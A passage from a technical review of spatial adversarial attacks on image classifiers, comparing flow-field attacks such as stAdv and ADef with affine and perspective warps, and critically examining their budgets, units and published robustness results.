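to keep its determinant at 1 and so prevent the cloud from shrinking to a point. But dividing a 6×6 matrix by a number $c$ divides its determinant by $c^6$, so this rule turns a determinant of $c$ into $c^{-5}$. A determinant of 0.5 becomes 32, and applying the rule again gives about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The correct divisor is the sixth root of the determinant. If the program followed the printed formula, the cloud would have swung between enormous and tiny. Without the rescaling, the networks reached 34.48% and 31.87% on unaltered digits, so the formula can't be the only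 problem. These experiments say little about how well CMA-ES could work as an attack, because Barbany Mayor used it only for training.

GeoRobust has given more convincing results without gradients. Wang and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with four parameters: rotation up to 20°, two shifts up to 22.4 pixels and uniform scaling up to 10%. It reduced accuracy from 74% to 46%, as did a grid search, while random search reduced it to 49%. With rotation alone, all three methods reduced it to 58%. The gap between random search and the other two methods thus grows slowly with the number of parameters.

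The computation needed for GeoRobust's guarantee grows faster. With $n$ parameters, the upper limit on the iterations needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the worst loss is proportional to $(K/\varepsilon)^n$, where $K$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change across the box. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this limit by 8 for a rotation and two shifts, by 64 for an affine warp and by 256 for a perspective warp.

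## Attacks that move each pixel separately

The best-known local attack is stAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. The attacker chooses a flow vector $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$ for each output pixel $(u, v)$, and the pixel takes its colour from the input at $(u + \Delta u, v + \Delta v)$, using the same bilinear blending as an affine warp.

Each pixel has one two-number vector, shared by all its colour channels, so a flow field has 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 178,802 for a 299 × 299 ImageNet image. A global warp has only six or eight. stAdv computes a separate field for each image, while *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) describes a variant in which one field of the same size has to work on many images.

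The count somewhat overstates the attacker's freedom, because moving a pixel's source within an evenly coloured area changes nothing. Still, the flow field can do everything an affine warp can. The affine warp with increments $e_{jk}$ is simply the field

$$f(x, y) = (e_{11}x + e_{12}y + e_{13},\;\; e_{21}x + e_{22}y + e_{23})$$

so the affine warps form a six-dimensional slice of the 2,048-dimensional space of flow fields. If the limits on a flow attack admit a given set of affine warps, a perfect search over flow fields does at least as much damage as a perfect search over those warps. Real searches are imperfect, and the usual limits on flow fields exclude most affine warps.

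### The loss and the smoothness penalty

Xiao and colleagues look for a flow field that makes the network predict a chosen wrong label $t$. They minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau L_{\text{flow}}(f), \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} g_i - g_t,\; 0\Big)$$

where $g_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ on the warped image. If "stop sign" scores 5 and the target "speed limit" scores 3, the first term is 2. It reaches zero once the target has the highest score, and from then on only the second term matters, so the search has no reason to deform the picture any further.

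The second term is a smoothness penalty. It compares each pixel's vector with those of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(p)$:

$$L_{\text{flow}}(f) = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

A translation gives every pixel the same vector, so the differences between vectors are all zero and there is no penalty, however far the picture moves. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about constant fields and adds that long, closely spaced vectors with different directions incur a large penalty.

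For an affine warp, two horizontal neighbours always differ by $(e_{11}, e_{21})$ and two vertical neighbours by $(e_{12}, e_{22})$. On an image $n$ pixels wide, counting each pair from both sides, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{flow}} = 2n(n-1)\left(\sqrt{e_{11}^2 + e_{21}^2} + \sqrt{e_{12}^2 + e_{22}^2}\right)$$

For a 10° rotation, each root is 0.174, so the total is about 690 on a 32×32-pixel image if displacements are in pixels. The average displacement is about 2.1 pixels. A field of vectors with that length and random directions would give a total of about 11,000, so the rotation's total is low for the amount of movement it produces.

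Rotating the whole image incurs a large penalty compared with a small local change. Sliding a 10×10 patch by one pixel and leaving everything else in place has a penalty of only 80, because neighbouring displacement vectors differ only along the patch's border. A rotation with the same penalty turns the picture by 1.2° and moves its corner pixels by less than half a pixel. The penalty therefore allows global motion but doesn't favour it, except for pure translation.

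This fits what Sun and colleagues saw when they ran the attack, which moved pixels locally in particular regions whatever the value of $\tau$. They attribute this to the optimisation having no formula for a rotation or other shape. Another possible reason is that changing $\tau$ multiplies the penalties above for the rotation and the patch by the same factor, so the patch's penalty stays smaller.

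Xiao and colleagues set $\tau = 0.05$ and minimise the sum with L-BFGS, a method that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the function curves. A line search then picks the length of each step. This takes more computation than simple gradient steps.

### How well stAdv works

The attack reached its target label in 99.95% to 100% of cases on standard MNIST networks, and in 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 ResNets. For ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues show example images but report no success rate. In one example, the attack makes the classifier label a mountain bike as a goldfish, a Maltese dog or a tabby cat, and nearly 90% of the flow falls on the bike.

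A success rate near 100% is hard to interpret without knowing how far the pixels moved. The published average flow on the ImageNet images is 0.0002, with no unit. The unit is almost certainly not pixels, because a shift that small would change even a black-and-white edge by much less than one of the 256 brightness levels. If the flow is a fraction of the image width, the averages are about 0.06 pixels on ImageNet, 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST.

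Tests on people give better evidence that the changes are small. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers an original photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the warped version in 47% of 2,740 answers, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell. But a picture can look realistic and still look different from the original. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a stricter test, in which people saw the two images one after the other and said whether they were the same. They answered "different" for 8%, 17% and 37% of the stAdv pairs at a small, medium and large bound, and for 4% of identical pairs. At the medium bound, the attack lowered a standard network's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 89.1% to zero.

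Xiao and colleagues also attacked networks adversarially trained on pixel perturbations. Their flow attack, stAdv, succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases. Two pixel attacks, the fast gradient sign method and an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, succeeded in at most 9% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues conclude that flow attacks are harder to defend against.

I think that comparison flatters stAdv, because the pixel attacks in it look weak.

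Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, tested a pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network of a similar design. Twenty steps of PGD on the pixel values made it misclassify 48% of the images it had classified correctly, and a flow attack did so for 47%. When Xiao and colleagues tested such a network, the pixel attacks succeeded 14% to 15% of the time and stAdv 32%. Part of the difference may come from Xiao and colleagues' use of target labels, because causing a specific wrong label is harder than causing any wrong label.

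"Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples" also tests blurring as a defence. Averaging each 3×3 block of pixels restored the right label for 45% to 50% of the stAdv images on CIFAR-10 and 59% to 80% on MNIST. When the blur was included in the network under attack, the attack's success rate went back to nearly 100%.

### ADef: a deformation built from linear steps

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) searches for the smallest flow field that changes the label, much as ManiFool searches for the smallest warp. It adapts DeepFool, an earlier attack that finds small pixel perturbations by treating the network as linear at each step.

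Let $g$ be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, which is negative at the start. Let the vector $d_p$ hold the rates at which $g$ rises as the source position of pixel $p$ moves right and down. For small displacements $\tau_p$ (here $\tau$ is the flow field, not the weight in stAdv),

$$g(\tau) \approx g(0) + \sum_p d_p \cdot \tau_p$$

Many fields bring the right-hand side to zero. ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements:

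$$\tau_p = -\frac{g(0)}{\sum_r |d_r|^2}\, d_p$$

Suppose the gap is −2 and only two pixels matter, with horizontal slopes of 3 and 1. The squares of the slopes add up to 10, so each pixel moves by 2/10 of its slope, which gives 0.6 and 0.2. The predicted gain is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.2 = 2$, just enough to close the gap.

Each $d_p$ is the network's sensitivity to the pixel's value multiplied by the slope of the image at that point. It is zero in evenly coloured areas, so the attack mostly moves pixels at edges. Xiao and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their flow fields.

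ADef also smooths the field with a Gaussian filter $S$, which averages each vector with those around it. A field that was only smoothed would no longer satisfy the equation, so the algorithm filters $d$ twice and rescales the result, giving $-g(0)\,S(Sd)/\|Sd\|^2$. It then warps the image, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the label changes, which takes four to seven rounds on average.

Alaifari and colleagues count an attack as successful if the label changes and no pixel moves more than 3 pixels. The last column shows the average, over successful attacks, of the largest displacement in each attack.

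| Network | Accuracy without attack | ADef success | Largest displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | 98.99% | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels |
| MNIST, second network | 98.91% | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels |

These were the first published success rates for deformations on ImageNet. A displacement of 0.6 pixels is 0.2% of the width of an Inception image, while 1.2 pixels is 4% of the width of an MNIST image. The photographs are so much easier to attack even though ADef targeted only the second most likely label on ImageNet and every wrong label on MNIST.

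Making neighbouring pixels move together weakens the attack. On Inception-v3, ADef succeeded on 99.12% of images without smoothing and on 67.54% with a smoothing filter whose standard deviation was 8 pixels, while the average largest displacement rose from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels. Alaifari and colleagues point out that the 3-pixel limit exaggerates this drop, because people may not notice a smooth deformation even when it moves pixels further than that.

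Pixel-based adversarial training protected better against ADef than against stAdv. ADef succeeded on 6.67% and 20.35% of images for the two MNIST networks trained this way. The second network has the same architecture as one of Xiao and colleagues' networks, on which stAdv succeeded in 28% of cases. Training on ADef's own deformations protected less, leaving success rates of 54% and 45%. These results are all for handwritten digits, where the training perturbations could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, far more than is usual for photographs.

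### Displacement budgets

The smoothness penalty doesn't limit the size of a deformation. A translation by half the image incurs no penalty, and the attack can still use a rough field if that lowers the first term enough. Zhang and Wang object that such a penalty doesn't measure the attack's strength, so one can't use it to compare networks. They instead limit the length of every flow vector to $\epsilon$, which they set to about 1% of the image width, or 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10.

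The search is PGD with two changes. First, the attack scales each pixel's gradient to length 1 before taking a step, because a sign step would push every vector along a diagonal. Second, after the step, it shortens any vector longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$. The test attack starts from a random field and takes 20 steps of 0.15 pixels.

Gradient search works well here, unlike in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments with rotations. When a source position moves by at most 0.3 pixels, the gradients from bilinear interpolation stay fairly accurate. Small displacements can also change pixel values a lot. Across a sharp black-and-white edge, a shift of 0.3 pixels changes a value by 30% of its range, almost ten times the 8/255 limit common for pixel perturbations on CIFAR-10.

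The budget greatly affects how robust a network appears. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* gives results for stAdv with a different fixed bound, again on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under attack in percent.

| Training | Zhang and Wang | *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| On pixel perturbations | 45.6 | 4.8 |
| On the flow attack itself | 70.8 | 53.9 |

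A standard network fails completely in both columns. A pixel-trained network keeps just over half its accuracy in one and almost none in the other. The columns also differ in their networks and search methods, but the different bounds are the most likely cause of this gap. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) varied the bound of a flow attack against a single network trained on $\ell_2$ pixel perturbations. The network seemed to resist the attack at small distortions and failed at large ones.

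Defending against flow attacks and pixel perturbations together is still difficult. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with RAMP, a method meant to balance several kinds of attack, and included stAdv in the training. The network kept 24.0% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack but only 5.4% under stAdv.

Limiting how far each pixel can move doesn't by itself keep an image smooth. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) shows that moving every pixel independently by up to one pixel can make an image look pixelated. Kang and colleagues avoid this by letting the attacker choose a displacement field with vectors of limited size, then blurring the field before applying it. Ruoss and colleagues instead limit both the displacement of each pixel and the difference between neighbouring vectors.

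The second limit matters when comparing these attacks with global warps. Under Zhang and Wang's budget of 0.3 pixels, a 32-pixel image can rotate by at most 0.8°, because the corner pixels reach the limit first. A 10° rotation needs a budget of 3.8 pixels, and a flow attack with that budget and no smoothness limit could scramble the picture beyond recognition. In the 10° rotation, neighbouring vectors differ by only 0.17 pixels. This difference is the same everywhere because displacement grows evenly with distance from the centre, although Ruoss and colleagues write that even small rotations also need a large limit on the difference, because of a singularity at the centre. Limits of 3.9 pixels on displacement and 0.18 pixels on the difference between neighbours would therefore allow the rotation and still rule out the scrambling.

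## Affine and flow attacks compared on the same models

Published accuracies under affine and flow attacks usually come from different networks, losses and search methods, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of warp is stronger. In work first posted in 2021, Sun and colleagues removed these differences by attacking the same networks with both kinds of warp, using PGD to increase the same cross-entropy loss. Their affine attack adds increments to the six matrix entries. Their flow attack replaces stAdv's smoothness penalty with a limit on each component of each flow vector, so both searches step by the sign of the gradient and keep each parameter within set bounds.

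### Scores for standard and pixel-trained networks

Sun and colleagues run each attack with 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, and with 5, 10, 15 and 20 on MNIST. The score is the network's average accuracy across the four step counts, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The accuracies evidently count only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, because one CIFAR-10 network scores 82.45% under the flow attack but classifies only 56.39% of unaltered images correctly.

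The pixel-trained networks in the table were trained on images with PGD perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 0.031 for the photographs, on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Dataset | Standard, flow | Standard, affine | Pixel-trained, flow | Pixel-trained, affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.34 | 57.28 | 72.29 | 18.94 |
| Caltech-256 | 34.59 | 49.73 | 87.96 | 21.71 |
| MNIST | 14.36 | 16.70 | 38.23 | 12.77 |

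On standard networks, the flow attack was stronger on all three datasets, by 48 points on CIFAR-10, 15 on Caltech-256 and 2 on MNIST. On pixel-trained networks, the affine attack was stronger on all three, by 53 points on CIFAR-10, 66 on Caltech-256 and 25 on MNIST. Pixel training raised accuracy under the flow attack and lowered it under the affine attack.

Sun and colleagues also trained a series of networks, each with more PGD iterations than the last. As the number of iterations increased, accuracy under the flow attack rose steadily, while accuracy under the affine attack fluctuated and tended to fall. They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between robustness to pixel perturbations and robustness to global warps, but that robustness to flow attacks increases with robustness to pixel perturbations.

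### Sparse and dense saliency maps

Their explanation relies on saliency maps, which show how strongly the correct label's score depends on the value of each pixel. A raw map is noisy, so they average the slopes over $n = 100$ copies of the image with random noise $q_i$ added:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f_y(x + q_i)}{\partial x}$$

On Caltech-256, the maps of pixel-trained networks are sparse, with large values at relatively few pixels, mostly along the object's outline. Networks trained on the flow attack also have extreme values along outlines, such as the border between a horse and its background, but their maps are noisier. Networks trained on the affine attack have dense maps, with values spread smoothly over much of the picture and less emphasis on outlines. Sun and colleagues argue that a network must use many pixel locations to cope with objects that turn and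 move. Pixel training pushes a network towards a sparse map, which would help against flow attacks and hurt against affine ones.

The numerical evidence for this is thin. For each test image, Sun and colleagues subtract one network's map from another's and compute the skewness of the differences, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. Two maps with the same statistics should give a skewness near zero, but so can two very different maps. If the values in both maps are spread symmetrically around zero, one map's values can be ten times as large as the other's and the skewness will still be zero. The link between the maps and robustness is also only a correlation, because they didn't make a network's map denser and check whether affine attacks became less effective.

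Pixel training helps against small flows for a more direct reason. It aims to make the loss less sensitive to pixel values, and a tiny displacement affects the loss only through those values. The same argument applies to a tiny affine warp, but not to one that moves pixels by several pixel widths.

### Every affine warp is also a flow

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) also treats affine warps as a special case of flow fields. If both attacks have the same limit on how far any pixel may move, the flow attack can use any affine warp that fools the network, so accuracy under the best flow attack can't be higher than under the best affine attack. This holds for every network, including a pixel-trained one, provided both attacks use the same interpolation and padding and no extra smoothness limit excludes the affine warps. Perspective warps are flow fields too, so the argument also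 covers them.

Two perfect attacks with the same displacement limit therefore could not produce the reversal in the table, so it must come from unequal limits, imperfect searches, or both.

### How much a shift loses to cancellation

The inclusion argument allows the two attacks to be equally strong. To estimate the difference, start with a horizontal shift. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss rises as the source position of pixel $i$ moves right. A flow attack can move each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss, but a shift has to move them all the same way. For a small displacement limit $\delta$ along the axis, the gains are

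$$\text{flow: } \delta \sum_i |g_i| \qquad\qquad \text{shift: } \delta\, \Big|\sum_i g_i\Big|$$

If four pixels have slopes 3, −2, 2 and −1, the flow gains $8\delta$, but the shift gains only $2\delta$ because most of the slopes cancel.

Suppose that all $N$ slopes have the same size $g$ and that each is independently positive or negative with equal probability. The flow gains $Ng\delta$. The sum of the slopes has a mean of zero and a variance of $Ng^2$, so its typical size is $\sqrt{N}\,g$ and the shift gains about $\sqrt{N}\,g\delta$. The flow therefore gains about $\sqrt{N}$ times as much as the shift, which is 32 times for a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels and 224 times for a $224 \times 224$ photograph.

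The other four affine entries make up little of this loss. In coordinates from −1 to 1, keeping the horizontal movement of every pixel within $\delta$ requires

$$|e_{11}| + |e_{12}| + |e_{13}| \le \delta$$

because the three terms add up at one of the corners. The gain is linear in the entries, so the best choice spends the whole allowance on the entry with the steepest slope. Under the coin-toss assumption, being able to choose among three entries raises the average gain by only about a quarter compared with a shift.

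This calculation is idealised because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same edge, and moving them together may have a similar effect on the loss. If the signs agree within blocks of 4×4 pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has only 64 independent blocks and the factor falls from 32 to 8. If only 100 scattered pixels have a nonzero slope, the factor is 10. The calculation also applies only to the start of the search, where displacements are small enough for the slopes to stay accurate.

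### The units of the two bounds

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues report a flow bound of 0.3 for all three datasets but don't give its unit. Their combined attack adds the flow vectors directly to the positions the matrix produces, so the flow must use the same coordinates as the matrix, which run from −1 to 1. A bound of 0.3 is therefore 4.8 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, enough to scramble it.

The flow attack's step size is 0.01 on MNIST, 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00001 on Caltech-256, compared with 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 for the matrix entries in the affine attack. If both searches start from the unwarped image, the flow attack runs out of steps before it reaches the stated bound on all three datasets, so the bound has no effect. The table shows the largest possible movement along one axis, in pixels, from the weakest setting to the strongest. The Caltech-256 values are based on an assumed image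 width of 224 pixels, the usual input size for the pre-trained ResNet-18 in these tests.

| Dataset | Flow, any pixel | Affine, centre | Affine, corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 to 2.8 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 to 0.24 | 2.4 to 12 | 7.2 to 36 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.003 to 0.017 | 34 to 112 | 101 to 336 |

On CIFAR-10, the affine attack can move the centre of the image 50 times as far as the flow attack can move any pixel, and a corner 150 times as far. On Caltech-256, the affine attack can move even the centre more than 6,000 times as far.

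Units matter just as much in other comparisons. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) lists a stAdv bound of 0.05 with 100 steps on CIFAR-10. Without a unit, 0.05 could mean 0.05 pixels, 0.8 pixels if coordinates run from −1 to 1, or 1.6 pixels if the bound is a fraction of the image width.

### What unequal budgets do to the gap on standard networks

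The affine attack did less damage to standard networks despite having a much larger budget, so unequal budgets can't explain why the flow attack did more. With equal displacement limits, the affine attack would have done even worse, since a limit of 0.24 pixels allows a CIFAR-10 image to turn by only about 0.9°. The flow attack needed very little movement. The networks' four accuracies under this attack on CIFAR-10 add up to 37.36, so the accuracy after three steps was at most 37.36%. By then, no pixel could have moved by more than 0.05 pixels along either axis.

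Cancellation doesn't explain the size of the gap either. On CIFAR-10, each affine step is 50 times as long as a flow step, which more than offsets the factor of 32 lost to cancellation. On Caltech-256, affine steps are 10,000 times as long, and the factor lost is only 224. If the initial slopes held over the whole step, the affine attack should have raised the classifier's loss faster on both datasets. Under this idealised calculation, the affine attack should be weaker only on MNIST, where its steps are 10 times as long and the factor lost is 28. Yet the measured gap is smallest on MNIST.

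The more likely cause is that the affine search takes steps too large for its gradients to remain reliable. A single affine step can move the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.4 pixels along each axis, and the corner of a Caltech-256 image by 34. A flow step on CIFAR-10 moves a pixel by only 0.016 pixels, which is small enough for the gradients to remain reliable. Much of the 57.28% probably reflects a poor search, since a grid search over rotations and shifts alone reduced Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network to 2.80% accuracy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and the 57.28% includes a weak setting that allows only about 9° of rotation.

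The affine score also has an error in the opposite direction, because the bound of 1.0 on the photographs lets the attack produce mirror images and, on Caltech-256, even a single flat colour. This bound doesn't preserve the label, yet the score counts every wrong answer on these images as a success for the attack. Leaving out unreadable images would raise the affine score and widen the gap to the flow attack, whereas a better search would do the opposite. Nobody can tell from the published averages which correction is larger.

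The MNIST bound of 0.3 is safer, but it still lets the attack enlarge and shift a digit at once, so that part of the digit leaves the frame.

### What unequal budgets do to the reversal

On Caltech-256, the flow budget is so small that the high score of the pixel-trained network follows almost directly from its training. After fifteen steps, a source position has moved by at most 0.0168 pixels along each axis. The blended value then takes at most

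$$1 - (1 - 0.0168)^2 \approx 0.033$$

of its weight from other pixels, so no pixel value can change by more than 3.3% of its range. Training covered changes of up to 3.1%. With ten steps or fewer, the largest possible change is 2.2%, and every image that the flow attack can produce lies inside the set of pixel perturbations used in training. The network's score of 87.96% under the flow attack, slightly above its 82.43% under PGD on the pixel values, is therefore mostly another measurement of its robustness to pixel perturbations.

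The overlap is partial on CIFAR-10. Three flow steps can change a pixel value by up to 9% of its range and fifteen steps by up to 42%, but changes this large occur only next to very sharp edges.

Larger flow budgets shrink or remove the advantage of pixel training. On CIFAR-10, a pixel-trained network kept 45.6% accuracy under Zhang and Wang's budget of 0.3 pixels, but only 4.8% under the stronger flow attack in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. With the 0.3-pixel budget, pixel training raised accuracy from 0.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of similar small photographs) and from 7.3% to 76.7% on SVHN (house-number photographs). The stronger attack left a pixel-trained network with 4.6% on 100 ImageNet classes. Pixel training helped in all these tests, which supports the positive link Sun and colleagues found, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the dataset and the flow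 attack. Accuracies near 5% are well below the 18.94% that Sun and colleagues' affine attack left on CIFAR-10, so the reversal would probably disappear with a stronger flow attack.

The drop in accuracy under the affine attack may have a different cause. Engstrom and colleagues saw a similar drop on CIFAR-10 when they searched for warps by gradient. But when they used the worst of 10 random warps, accuracy was almost the same with and without pixel training, and under grid search the pixel-trained network was slightly more accurate. Pixel training seems to have made damaging warps easier to find by gradient, but not more common. If the same happened in the tests by Sun and colleagues, their CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence for a fundamental trade-off. The evidence is stronger on MNIST, where pixel training also lowered accuracy under grid search.

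### Searching over the matrix and the flow together

Sun and colleagues also combine the two attacks. The source position of pixel $i$ becomes

$$s_i = (I + E)\,p_i + w_i$$

where $I + E$ is the affine matrix, $p_i$ the pixel's own position and $w_i$ its flow vector. On CIFAR-10 the attacker adjusts 2,054 numbers at once, six for the matrix and 2,048 for the flow. Each PGD iteration takes sign steps on all of them, with one step size and bound for the matrix entries and another for the flow. The resulting images show local displacements of pixels and a change of the overall shape at the same time.

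An unlimited flow could produce the same images without the matrix, but the matrix makes the search faster. On CIFAR-10, one matrix step can shift the picture by 0.8 pixels, while the flow alone would need 50 steps in the same direction at every pixel to move it as far.

Sun and colleagues plot the loss of the combined attack on CIFAR-10 and find a much more regular surface than Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts. The surface curves upwards near the starting point, so the slope grows as the search moves away. It curves downwards in every direction around the final point, as expected at a maximum. Sun and colleagues conclude that adding the flow largely removes the problem of many local maxima.

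The plots don't establish that much, because they show slices through a space of 2,054 dimensions, at a scale that depends on how the plotting method normalises each direction. When the flow is held at zero, the loss in the combined attack is the same function of the six matrix entries as in the affine attack alone, with all the same local maxima. The flow can still help the search escape a local maximum, but the search could then fool the network with a local deformation and never find the most damaging rotation.

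Training on the combined attack raised the score under the affine attack from 16.70% to 78.76% on MNIST and from 49.73% to 65.04% on Caltech-256, but lowered it from 57.28% to 40.96% on CIFAR-10. The score under the flow attack rose on all three datasets, most on CIFAR-10, from 9.34% to 83.63%. The drop under the affine attack on CIFAR-10 is surprising, because the training included affine warps. Perhaps training made the loss smoother, so that the affine search found damaging warps it had missed on the standard network. A grid search on both networks could test this.

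Sun and colleagues got more balanced results by training on the losses for unaltered images, pixel perturbations, flow attacks and affine attacks together. Their method, Pareto adversarial training, recomputes the weights of the four losses at every training step. It makes the weighted losses as equal as possible while holding the weighted sum of the three attack losses at a chosen level. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 51.65% under pixel perturbations, 80.38% under the flow attack and 66.36% under the affine attack. Fixed equal weights gave 49.68%, 79.88% and 64.98%, so most of the improvement came from including every attack in training rather than from adjusting the weights.

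### What a fair limit would be

Comparing global and local attacks at equal displacement has a drawback, because a limit large enough for a useful rotation also lets an unsmoothed flow scramble the image. Zhang and Wang report that at a one-pixel limit their attack still preserves the overall structure of a CIFAR-10 image, though the image looks less like the original than at smaller limits.

A limit on the total size of the field puts global warps at an even greater disadvantage. Alfarra and colleagues prove a guarantee for all flow fields whose $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared displacements, stays below a threshold. Shifting a whole CIFAR-10 image by one pixel gives a norm of $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, while shifting only a 10×10 patch by one pixel gives 10. The norm of a one-pixel shift also grows with resolution, to 224 for a 224×224 image, although the shift becomes harder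 to see. Alfarra and colleagues note that a limit on such a high-dimensional field may cover only imperceptible deformations, so they give separate guarantees for the few parameters of a rotation or an affine warp.

Human judgement is another possible basis for comparison. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* used a same-or-different test to match the bounds of different attacks by how often people noticed a change. This works for attacks meant to be invisible, but people would notice a 10° rotation almost every time, even though nobody would label the image differently.

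For warps, it is better to ask people which label they would give. Researchers could raise each attack's limit until, say, 5% of viewers no longer choose the original label, and then compare the attacks at those limits. The affine attack would be allowed a much larger displacement than the flow attack, so the result would no longer follow from the inclusion argument. Each attack would also need a search suited to it.

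## A perspective attack with three parameters

The warps compared so far have been affine at most. Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, attack with homographies and also ask people to label the warped images. They consider it hard to limit all eight coefficients in a way that keeps the image visually acceptable, so they derive the whole matrix from three parameters.

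### From three factors to a matrix

In coordinates from −1 to 1, with the origin at the centre and $y$ pointing down, the attack starts from three points on the image border:

$$A = (-1, \tfrac13), \qquad B = (\tfrac13, -1), \qquad C = (1, 1)$$

Lines from the centre to these points cut the image into three parts of equal area. The attack multiplies each point by its own factor between 0.2 and 1, which moves the points straight towards the centre, to $\alpha A$, $\beta B$ and $\gamma C$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.6$, $A$ moves to $(-0.6, 0.2)$.

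Three pairs of points are too few for a homography, so Naderi and colleagues add the three border points opposite the first three and send them to the midpoints of the new triangle's sides:

$$-C \to \frac{\alpha A + \beta B}{2}, \qquad -A \to \frac{\beta B + \gamma C}{2}, \qquad -B \to \frac{\alpha A + \gamma C}{2}$$

One printed coordinate doesn't match its midpoint and looks like a misprint. The paper shifts the midpoints by a pixel or two, because no invertible homography can send three points that form a triangle to three points on one line. Even with this shift, six pairs give twelve equations for eight unknowns, so the matrix can fit them only approximately.

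It isn't clear how the matrix is fitted to the point pairs. The paper describes using a module from Kornia, an image-processing library, to adjust the matrix by gradient descent so that the pixel difference between the original and the transformed image shrinks. But that difference is smallest when the image doesn't move, and it doesn't involve the point pairs. The obvious alternative is a least-squares fit to the six pairs. The estimates of size and rotation below assume such a fit, with the transformation simplified to an affine map.

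Setting all three factors to 1 still changes the image, because $A$, $B$ and $C$ stay in place but the top left corner is supposed to move to $(-\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$. The best affine fit to the six pairs shrinks the image to about 74% of its original width. If all three factors are 0.2, the width falls to about 15% of the original, or 5 pixels for a 32-pixel image.

Naderi and colleagues list rotation among the changes their attack covers, but the geometry hardly allows it. The affine warp through the three main pairs has the left block

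$$\frac{3}{16}\begin{bmatrix} 3\alpha + \tfrac{\beta}{3} + 2\gamma & 2\gamma - \alpha - \beta \\ 2\gamma - \alpha - \beta & \tfrac{\alpha}{3} + 3\beta + 2\gamma \end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix is symmetric, so it squeezes the picture along two perpendicular directions without rotating it. With the other three pairs included, the best affine fit rotates the picture by less than half a degree, whatever the factors. The attack therefore includes almost none of the rotations that greatly reduced accuracy in Engstrom and colleagues' tests.

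### A discriminator in place of a bound

To keep the images natural, Naderi and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator with three convolutional layers, to tell warped images from originals. It trains while the attack runs. The attack looks for

$$\max_{\alpha,\beta,\gamma}\; L(x', y) + W L_D$$

where $L$ is the classifier's cross-entropy on the warped image $x'$, $L_D$ is the discriminator's own loss, averaged over originals and warped images, and $W = 100$. (The printed formula asks for a minimum, but the text explains that both losses should rise.) A warp gains from the second term if the discriminator mistakes the result for an original.

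This is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The discriminator's loss is also a cross-entropy, so its slope is tiny when the discriminator is confident and right. When it assigns a 99% probability to a warped image being warped, the slope is a fiftieth of its size at 50%, so the discriminator has the least influence on the images that look most obviously warped. It also measures whether an image looks processed, and an image can look processed but be easy to label, or look unprocessed but be hard to label.

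The factors the attack settled on also show little sign that the discriminator restrained it. They average 0.58 to 0.63 on every network outside ImageNet, close to the 0.6 average of uniform random draws between 0.2 and 1. On ImageNet the averages are higher, 0.66 to 0.79, so the discriminator may have had some effect there. Naderi and colleagues report no run without the discriminator.

The human test is better evidence that warping preserves the correct labels. Naderi and colleagues warped 100 MNIST digits and 100 SVHN house numbers and showed each image to 11 volunteers, who could choose a digit or say it looked like none. The majority chose the correct digit for 98% of the MNIST images and 89% of the SVHN images, which gives the published average of 93.5%. The classifiers got more than 90% of the warped images wrong, so if the samples are representative, at least 90% of the MNIST images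 and about 80% of the SVHN images must have been both readable and misclassified.

A majority vote is a lenient standard, because an image passes even if five of the eleven people misread it. The volunteers also saw no photographs of objects. People can still read a digit shrunk to half its size, but they may not recognize a frog in a 32-pixel photograph shrunk by the same amount.

### The damage on six datasets

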